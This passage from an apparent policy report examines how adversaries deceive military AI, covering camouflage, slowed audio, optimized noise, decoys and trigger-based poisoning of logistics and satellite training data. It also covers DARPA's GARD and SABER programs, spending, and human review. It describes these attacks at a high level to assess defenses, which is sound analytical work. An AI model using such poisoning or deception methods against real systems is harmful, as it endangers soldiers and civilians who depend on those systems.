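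Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker may change. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop or distort the picture as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. The researchers found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need to make a change people couldn't distinguish from the original, although most of the defense literature assumed something close to this.

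They also doubted the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but does worse on ordinary signs. Suppose, using the ImageNet figures given earlier, that a robust model gets 79% of clean pictures and 62% of attacked ones right, while an ordinary model gets 87% of clean pictures right and every attacked one wrong. The robust model is more accurate overall only if more than about 11% of the pictures it receives have been attacked with tiny changes. If the enemy uses paint and nets instead, that share could easily be close to zero.

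At RAND, Zhang and colleagues used speech recordings to test the argument that an enemy will use the easiest trick that works. They imagined an enemy sending voice messages that its own side must understand, while eavesdropping software tries to identify the speaker. They compared an optimized attack, which adds computed noise too faint to hear, with three crude changes to recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers.

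| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimized noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Slowed down | 32% |

Slowing worked by reducing the sampling rate, the number of sound measurements per second. A 10% reduction, which a listener would not notice, did serious damage.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the optimized attack, because its inventors designed it to make software transcribe the wrong words, not to disguise a speaker. It was far stronger at its intended task. Zhang and colleagues used it to turn "we plan on retreating" into "continue forward", and confirmed that it could succeed every time, taking about a minute of computing per second of audio. A different attack, FAKEBOB, targets speaker recognition and does not need access to the model. It worked 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air, though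 typically with a loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room. When Zhang and colleagues sent their own clips over a real radio, there was so much static that the software couldn't transcribe even the unaltered ones.

These results should reassure anyone who worries mainly about optimized attacks, but they should still concern anyone who relies on the software, because 32% is a much worse result than 70% and the break-even test is the same however clever the deception was. A simple trick is worse news in one respect, since any opponent can use it without stealing a model or hiring a specialist.

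Crude tricks are easier for a defender to anticipate and counter than optimized attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest training the software on many sampling rates, or reducing every recording to the lowest one before analysis. They didn't test either remedy, but both are simple. Crude changes are also easier to detect. In a statistical plot of the recordings, the slowed, quiet and static-filled clips formed separate groups, while the optimized ones were much harder to tell from normal speech. Blocking the crude tricks may therefore push the enemy toward optimized attacks, so the argument that optimized attacks aren't worth the trouble could weaken as systems improve.

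### How quickly each side can change

Suppose the enemy introduces a new camouflage pattern every T days, and the defender needs R days to notice it, retrain the model and send out the update. The system is then degraded for a fraction R/T of the time. With a new pattern every 60 days, the system is degraded 23% of the time if the repair takes 14 days and 5% if it takes 3. If R is longer than T, the system is always degraded.

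The q of the break-even test also depends on how often the pattern fools the detector before and after the repair. Suppose a new pattern works 80% of the time before the repair and 10% afterwards. Over the whole 60 days, the enemy then deceives the system 26% of the time with the slow repair and 13.5% with the fast one. Both rates are well within what a cheap drone can tolerate. But both are also well above 4.8%, and even an instant repair would only get q down to 10%. Quick repair is a good way to keep a tolerable system useful, but it can't make a system safe for tasks in which a single error is a disaster.

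An average also doesn't show when the bad days occur. An enemy that has prepared a new pattern can save it for the first morning of an offensive, so that the three bad days come when they matter most.

The US Navy's underwater drones use AI models to tell mines from harmless objects such as fish traps. In an exercise in the fall of 2023, the time needed to update those models fell from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. The shipping news site gCaptain reports that the Navy can send new models to the drones remotely when they surface, and that deployment takes less than a week. If an enemy introduced a new pattern every 60 days, models that took six months to update would always be out of date, while a five-day update would leave the drones degraded about 8% of the time.

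Those times probably start once someone knows the model is failing and has pictures to train on. Zhang and colleagues say a software update takes hours and developing a fix takes days to weeks, but they call the time needed to detect the problem "highly variable" because it depends on luck and spot checks. If it takes 30 days to notice a new pattern and three to fix the model, the system is degraded 55% of the time, and halving the repair time would barely help.

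Defenders are especially slow to notice hidden vehicles, because an AI system produces no alert for a vehicle it misses. People can catch these misses by checking some of the footage in which the AI found nothing. If one such clip in a thousand contains a newly camouflaged truck and analysts review 100 clips a day, they will take ten days on average to find the first one. Decoys are easier to deal with, because analysts review them anyway and the defender can train on the images.

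In the static game described earlier, the attacker benefits from moving second. But repainting is slower than retraining, so in a long war the defender may be the one who moves second. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this matters because a pattern the enemy has already fixed produces a particular kind of picture, which the defender can collect and train on. The defender then has to handle only the pattern in use, not every possible pattern.

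This advantage shrinks if the enemy designs each pattern against the newest model, perhaps using a captured drone. Retraining on the old pattern may then do little to protect against the next one. The advantage disappears when the enemy can change its attack as quickly as the defender can update its software, as it can with altered radio signals and slowed recordings.

### Radio and radar in the Second World War

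Zhang and colleagues compare military AI to the radio and radar systems of the Second World War. Both sides kept fielding new equipment even though they expected the enemy to defeat it. The researchers conclude that militaries need to be quick to recognize that a system no longer works, withdraw it and issue a replacement.

The history supports them on several points. In July 1943, British bombers over Hamburg dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The British had held back the foil for more than a year because they feared Germany would copy it. German night fighters later received a radar on a frequency that the foil did not affect. In July 1944, one of those fighters landed in England by mistake, which helped the British soon learn to jam the new radar. No fix lasted, but both sides still found radar well worth having.

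Software makes the defender better off than in 1943, since Germany had to build and install new radars, whereas an army can send a retrained model to thousands of drones at once. In two other ways the defender is worse off. First, a radar operator whose screen fills with echoes knows immediately that something is wrong, but a drone operator whose detector misses a truck sees an ordinary road. Second, because of how radio waves behave, a new radar frequency defeated all foil cut to the old length. Zhang and colleagues say it is often trivial to train a model against a specific attack once someone has found it, but there is no comparable guarantee that the training will work on the next variation.

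### How well people do

Deception works on people too, so a fair test compares AI with the analysts and pilots it would assist or replace. Some of the best-documented figures come from the Kosovo war of 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days and the Serbs put out decoys. A pilot reported in NDU Press (2019) seeing more of them as the war went on.

NATO later checked its pilots' claims against cockpit video, satellite pictures and other sources. It validated 1,102 strikes on mobile targets, of which only 25 (2.3%) had hit decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000). But NATO could not confirm about half of the pilots' reports, and these may well include strikes on decoys.

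The Independent reported the results for tanks and self-propelled guns in more detail. NATO investigated 181 reported strikes. Inspectors found 26 destroyed vehicles on the ground, and other sources supported another 67 hits. Nineteen reports were duplicates, nine were hits on decoys, and 60 remained unconfirmed. Decoys therefore accounted for at least 5% of the reports, and would account for 38% if every unconfirmed report were also a hit on a decoy. The true share is probably much closer to 5%, since many of the 60 may have been misses or real hits that no second source confirmed.

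Even the number of tanks hit is in dispute.

| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serb military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The *Newsweek* figures came from a draft by inspectors who had searched the ground. Rebecca Grant, who had been a consultant to the US Air Force on the campaign, argues in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that the inspectors arrived after the Serbs had hauled damaged vehicles away on about a hundred heavy transporters. But the inspectors found no drag marks, and Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations list just nine fewer tanks in 2000 than in 1999. Those declarations may be unreliable, but NATO's count looks too high if it means tanks destroyed and not just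 hit.

Even a 38% error rate would be well within the break-even limit for bombs wasted on decoys, provided a bomb is cheap compared with a tank. The figures leave out the other error, hidden tanks that no pilot saw, because nobody counted them. They also show that a year after a war ended, even with inspectors on the ground, outsiders still couldn't agree on how often a deception had worked. Similar figures for the AI systems in Ukraine may never exist.

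The most recent published comparison of analysts and targeting software seems to date from 2024. In US tests, analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time. Maven had been trained mostly on deserts and did worse in other surroundings. The software has probably improved a lot since then. As far as is publicly known, the tests did not include an opponent trying to deceive the analysts or the software, so they can't show whether camouflage would widen or narrow the gap.

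Software can still be the better choice if it is much faster. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Suppose, for illustration, that software with 60% accuracy handles ten cases in the time an analyst with 84% accuracy handles one. The software then produces more total value as long as the harm from an error is less than about 1.3 times the benefit of a correct result. Above that ratio, the extra speed does more harm than good. In practice, people and software work together, and the tenfold figure describes their combined output.

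There is little public evidence that the combination makes fewer serious errors. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined US operations in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose after AI came into use. This doesn't prove that Maven was responsible, because the number of strikes that used it is still classified.

Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the Americans watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said the people inside were farm workers driving home. Two of them died and Barakat lost an arm, though the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. Maven's detection was correct and nobody had tried to interfere with it, but by Barakat's account, people misjudged who was in the vehicle.

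## What armed forces pay for and which tasks they give to AI

Armies already use AI for tasks that an enemy may try to disrupt, usually with a person approving the result before anyone fires. There are no good public measurements of how easily an enemy could deceive these systems, and US spending suggests that fielding them is a much higher priority than testing them against deception.

### Rival predictions

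One prediction is that armed forces will mostly limit AI to tasks that opponents don't interfere with. The best support for it is *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021), which argues that machine learning makes prediction easier, that this raises the value of good data and clear judgment, and that war often lacks both. For example, an army that wants to predict when its trucks will need new brakes has the repair records and can define exactly what counts as a failure, but when it looks for enemy trucks, the enemy controls their appearance.

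Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that commercial AI succeeds with the help of favorable institutions that may not exist in war. This argument is about where AI works well, which may differ from where armies will use it. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that people will become more important as militaries rely more on AI, which could be true even if armies use AI heavily in contested tasks.

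*Hacking AI* (Lohn 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues for caution on security grounds. Lohn used PGD to alter a photograph of a university building, and a common classifier that had labeled the building a castle then labeled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The attack took fewer than 20 lines of code and about a second to run. Lohn thought defenders were losing, partly because finding a new attack takes fewer resources than retraining a model. That is true for digital images, but much less so when an attack requires repainting a fleet of trucks.

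Lohn wanted policymakers to weigh the risk of machine learning in each military use rather than ban it. He expected robustness to come mainly from the design of the whole system, including backup components and people who can intervene. For example, a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign can still stop if its laser sensor detects crossing traffic.

This leads to a second prediction, that armies will use AI in contested tasks but have a person confirm what it finds. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point argued in an article for the Modern War Institute that a human must remain in the loop in any use of AI. They found a way to attack an imaginary system for recognizing enemy armored vehicles at every stage of its life cycle. For example, an enemy who knew that the system had been trained on tanks in desert camouflage could repaint its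 own tanks in woodland colors.

The best reason to expect this to work is that people and models often fail on different inputs. Faint pixel changes and zebra stripes on a truck, for example, don't fool a person. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, also predicts that the advantage will come from well-designed combinations of people and machines rather than from replacing military judgment with faster computation.

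The remaining possibility is that armies will accept the failures in exchange for speed and numbers. The strongest arguments for this are probably the break-even test for cheap drones and RAND's comparison with wartime radar.

An army could use all three approaches at once, in different tasks, so the predictions are about which one will dominate where an opponent is trying to interfere.

### GARD

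DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program because existing defenses protected only against specific attacks that their designers had anticipated (DARPA, 2019). In its program description, quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), DARPA called the field "increasingly pessimistic" because effective defenses might be much harder to develop than new attacks.

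GARD aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, build defenses that work against broad categories of attack, and test them in realistic scenarios. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four public results:

- Armory, a testbed for running repeatable evaluations of defenses
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of software for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a set of pictures for studying how well physical patches work against object detectors
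- a self-study course from Google Research with practice defenses, each built on a common idea.

These are mostly tools for testing whether a defense works. Paying for them was sensible because many inventors had tested their own defenses badly.

In March 2024, Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said that the agency's GARD program had built state-of-the-art defenses and that the Pentagon's central AI office had received some of its tools. He gave the example of a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports these remarks but gives no measurement of how well any military system resists such a sticker. "State of the art" was a modest standard at the time, since the best published models still failed on about 29% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

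### SABER

A year later, DARPA was seeking teams for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a program that is building a red team, which attacks military AI as an enemy would in order to find weaknesses. In a presentation of the same name, program manager Bastian (2025) told bidders that no such testing existed for AI in operational conditions and that forces were using battlefield AI "without knowing the risks".

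Bastian also pointed out in the slides that nobody had demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. The military therefore lacked good evidence either that its systems were robust or that the laboratory attacks would work on them. DARPA's *SABER* page makes the same two points.

SABER combines physical tricks, adversarial machine learning, hacking and electronic warfare. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that people had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training data. The program lasts about two years:

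1. Four months of preparation.
2. Nine months of attacks on a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. The red team tries to reduce its average speed.
3. Nine months of attacks on a drone with rotors. The red team tries to make its reconnaissance and strike missions fail.
4. A final stage in which the teams write up their methods and estimate the risks.

SABER could answer two questions that RAND's field trial left open. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider effects on several sensors, which should show how much sensor fusion helps. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much secrecy helps.

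Bastian's presentation scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the scaled time and cost of preparing the attack, and the θs are weights that add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. Each exercise has four experiments, and the goal is for R to be 40% higher in the last than in the first.

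Suppose the ground vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 10 km/h under attack, so P is 0.5. If T is 0.6, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 2, and the goal is 2.8. The red team could reach that by slowing the vehicle to about 1.4 km/h. It could also keep the vehicle at 10 km/h and prepare the attack in half the time for two thirds of the cost. Both results would be useful, but they mean very different things to someone deciding whether to rely on the vehicle, so the score alone isn't enough to judge whether a system is fit for use.

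SABER is still in progress. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reproduces the official notice of a $3,888,370 award to the defense contractor BAE Systems, dated February 1, 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the program's schedule started in February, the ground exercise would end around February 2027 and the drone exercise around November 2027. Part of the work is classified, so the most important results may never become public.

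Soldiers used self-driving vehicles before those results were available. SABER's FAQ indicates that its ground vehicle comes from RACER, a DARPA program for self-driving off-road vehicles. DARPA reports that a US Army cavalry regiment used RACER vehicles in November 2025, three months before BAE's award, while playing the enemy in a large exercise.

### Spending on robustness and on autonomy

No complete total exists for US spending on adversarial robustness, but the known amounts are tiny compared with spending on military AI and autonomy.

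| Item | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| SABER, BAE Systems | $3.9 million | Contract |
| SABER, Kitware | $4 million | Two-year contract |
| GARD, fiscal 2024 | $10 million | Budget request |
| AI Forward, DARPA's program for trustworthy AI, fiscal 2025 | $310 million | Budget request |
| AI Next, DARPA's earlier AI campaign | Over $2 billion | Total from 2018 to early 2024 |
| Military AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | $4.2 billion | Budget request |
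| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Budget request |

The infrastructure figure comes from Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. For the last row, Trimble reports in *Debrief* that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with about $225 million. The group took over Replicator, an earlier effort to field large numbers of cheap drones.

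The funding requested for the group is about 7,000 times the combined value of the two known SABER contracts. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because the group's money would pay for hardware as well as AI, and SABER probably has other contractors. Companies may also test their own products, and secret programs wouldn't appear in the table.

Congress also might not provide the money. According to Puresource News, only about $1 billion of the request is in the ordinary budget, and the rest depends on a separate spending bill. The Department of War's (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts such requests at $350 billion out of $1.45 trillion overall. Even if the group got only the $1 billion, that would be more than 100 times the value of the two contracts.

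Robustness tests can cost less than weapons, so a small share of spending doesn't prove neglect. A better reason for concern is that DARPA (2026) itself says some national security problems in AI remain "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. It made this argument for AI Forge, a new forum for universities, AI companies and government agencies. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* lists adversarial robustness among the forum's topics.

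### Rules on adaptive opponents

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be tested realistically and to function as expected against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. Its definition of failure includes those caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys.

The directive sets no minimum score, however. A detector that misses half of all camouflaged trucks might pass if its commanders expected that and considered it acceptable. Leaving out a minimum is reasonable in a general rule because the tolerable error rate varies so much between missions, but whoever runs the tests then has the difficult task of deciding how much error to accept.

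The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected count as semi-autonomous and normally don't need the extra approval from senior officials that fully autonomous weapons need. A drone that flies itself into a truck its operator has chosen would generally count as semi-autonomous.

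Target-nomination software is harder to classify, since it may never control a weapon itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the rules treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would also make sense for analyzing deception, because an error early in the chain can pass through every later stage.

The directive is now under revision. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgment. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it in late July. The deadline passed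 on September 3, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

If the new text still requires testing against adaptive opponents but allows less time for it, the requirement could become much less effective, because many laboratory defenses passed short tests but failed longer ones.

Other governments' public policies are less specific about deception. A 2022 British policy opposes weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context. NATO's 2021 principles call for testing the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its life. China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. None of these documents sets a minimum level of robustness, so all are compatible with fielding AI with known weaknesses.

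### Current uses by task

Documented uses in 2025 and 2026 range from predicting repairs to guiding explosives.

| Task | Example | Prediction it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics and maintenance | The US Air Force uses software to predict aircraft repairs | AI stays in uncontested tasks |
| Intelligence analysis with human review | Maven labels objects in drone and satellite imagery for people to check | Human confirmation |
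| Target nomination | Maven helped choose targets in the US war with Iran | Human confirmation, under pressure from speed |
| Autonomous terminal guidance | Hornet drones steer themselves into Russian trucks | Accepting failures, usually after a person picks the target |

The maintenance software is a major program. Its supplier, C3 AI, announced in May 2025 that the Air Force had raised the ceiling on its contract from $100 million to $450 million. This supports the view that AI spreads easily where an army controls the data, but it doesn't show that armies avoid contested tasks. Maintenance also gets less press than drones do, so the number of news reports is a poor guide to how much AI goes to each.

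Intelligence analysis is the clearest case of people confirming what the software finds. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, which suggests that allied commanders consider the software and analysts together good enough to use. They may be right, but the purchase doesn't show whether the two can withstand deception.

Target nomination uses much of the same software with less room for error. People still approve the targets, but an army that has struck more than 1,000 targets in a day will probably plan on that pace next time. Slowing down to check for deception would then mean giving up speed that its plans depend on.

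The use of terminal guidance is the best evidence that armies will accept failures. Ukraine kept using Hornets after the striped trucks appeared, although outsiders don't know how often the paint makes the drones miss. Jamming makes the choice easier, since a jammed drone without terminal guidance may be useless. The operator's decision before the guidance takes over still provides some protection, but nobody can correct a jammed drone that has locked onto the wrong object.

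The Pentagon is reorganizing around such weapons. Vincent (2026) reported on September 30, in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drone operations together. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The United States is therefore unlikely to confine AI to uncontested tasks, although the new command could insist on better testing.

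### How long a task stays uncontested

Adversaries may leave a task alone only because attacking it isn't yet worth the effort. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) expected machine-learning systems to become more attractive targets for deception as their military role grew. Their example was logistics planning, where false data could lead planners to make disastrous supply errors.

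An attack is worthwhile if its chance of success times the damage it would do exceeds its cost. If an attack costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of success, the damage has to be worth more than $10 million. Software that orders parts for one battalion probably isn't worth attacking. The same software might be worth attacking once it supplies a whole army, because the attack would do more damage and may cost no more than before.

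Lohn described how such an attack might work. An automatic system learns from past demand how many parts and supplies to send where. The attacker corrupts its records so that the system learns to send half the usual amount of tank oil to Syria in any month after more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan. The system works normally until the attacker arranges a large shipment of screws, and then the tanks run short of oil.

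The example is hypothetical, and a supply officer might well notice the missing oil. But an attack like this could happen long before any fighting and thousands of miles away from it. Lohn notes that changing a single training example can sometimes harm a model.

An opponent may be able to corrupt a detector's training data without access to the computers. Starck and his coauthors imagined a country that paints red stars on its armored vehicles in peacetime, knowing that foreign satellites are photographing them. A detector trained on those pictures learns to associate red stars with enemy vehicles. When war starts, the country removes the stars from its own vehicles to hide them, and could paint stars on civilian vehicles to draw fire.

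This would be cheap, but it might not work well. A detector trained on thousands of pictures would presumably learn the shape of the vehicles as well as the stars, and older pictures without stars would weaken its reliance on them. The defender could also test for that reliance by digitally erasing the stars and measuring how far the detector's confidence falls. But someone would first have to suspect the stars, and a subtler change might escape notice.

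Intelligence analysts face the same problem even far from the front, because the opponent supplies much of what they look at. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2025) lists corrupted data and spoofing by adversarial AI among the reasons intelligence services often lack the data to prevent surprises.

Some tasks will still be much harder to interfere with than others. Anyone with paint can change what a drone's camera records, whereas corrupting repair records usually means breaking into a network, which ordinary cybersecurity does something to prevent. If a maintenance forecast is wrong, a mechanic also has time to inspect the aircraft. But logistics loses some of this advantage when AI drives the supply trucks. Bastian made this point to SIGNAL Media, calling self-driving military vehicles another "threat surface". These trucks need cameras, and an enemy can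 mislead them by changing what is on the road.

An army deciding whether a task is contested should therefore consider how much access an opponent would need, how much damage an error would do and whether anyone would catch the error in time. An assessment made when a system was experimental may be badly out of date by the time thousands of soldiers depend on it.

### Human confirmation at high volume

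Nearly everyone recommends human review as a safeguard, but it is weakest when AI produces the most targets, because reviewers have less time for each one. If 1,000 targets in a day had arrived evenly, one would have come every 86 seconds, and ten teams sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes for each. The real reviewers may have had much longer, because planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war began, but they wouldn't have had that extra time for mobile targets such as trucks and launchers.

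If the number of detections grows but the number of reviewers doesn't, undetected decoys can increase faster than detections. Suppose a system produces 1,000 detections a day, 5% of them decoys, and reviewers with ten minutes for each detection catch 90% of the decoys. They miss five a day. If the system produces ten times as many detections, the same reviewers have one minute for each. If they then catch only half of the decoys, they miss 250 a day, fifty times as many as before.

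The result of the break-even test depends heavily on how many deceptions reviewers catch. In the friendly-fire example, an army could tolerate deception in 33% of uses if reviewers caught nine out of ten deceptions, but in only about 9% if they caught half.

People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defense battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, although no enemy was trying to deceive it, and the human operators did not catch the error. A British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had not prepared them well for false alarms.

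A reviewer's own perception is not reliable either. Waltzman and Szayna open their article with a story in which an enemy tricks an AI targeting system into mistaking grenade flashes for cannon fire, and American tank crews kill six of their own soldiers two miles away. They based the story on a real event in which the tanks had no computer vision. Having those crews check an AI's output might not have prevented the mistake.

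Reviewers add the most when they have evidence that the model didn't use. If a model mistakes an inflatable decoy for a truck in ordinary video, an analyst who looks at the same video may make the same mistake, whereas a thermal image could reveal the decoy at once. Even with such evidence, reviewers can't confirm a vehicle that the AI missed.

Waltzman and Szayna also recommend requiring operators to observe or interact with the system periodically, so that long periods of correct results don't make them careless. An army could go further by secretly adding known decoys to the stream of detections and recording how many its reviewers catch at different speeds. The test would cost very little compared with the weapons, and it would give commanders a number for how fast they can go before human confirmation becomes a formality.
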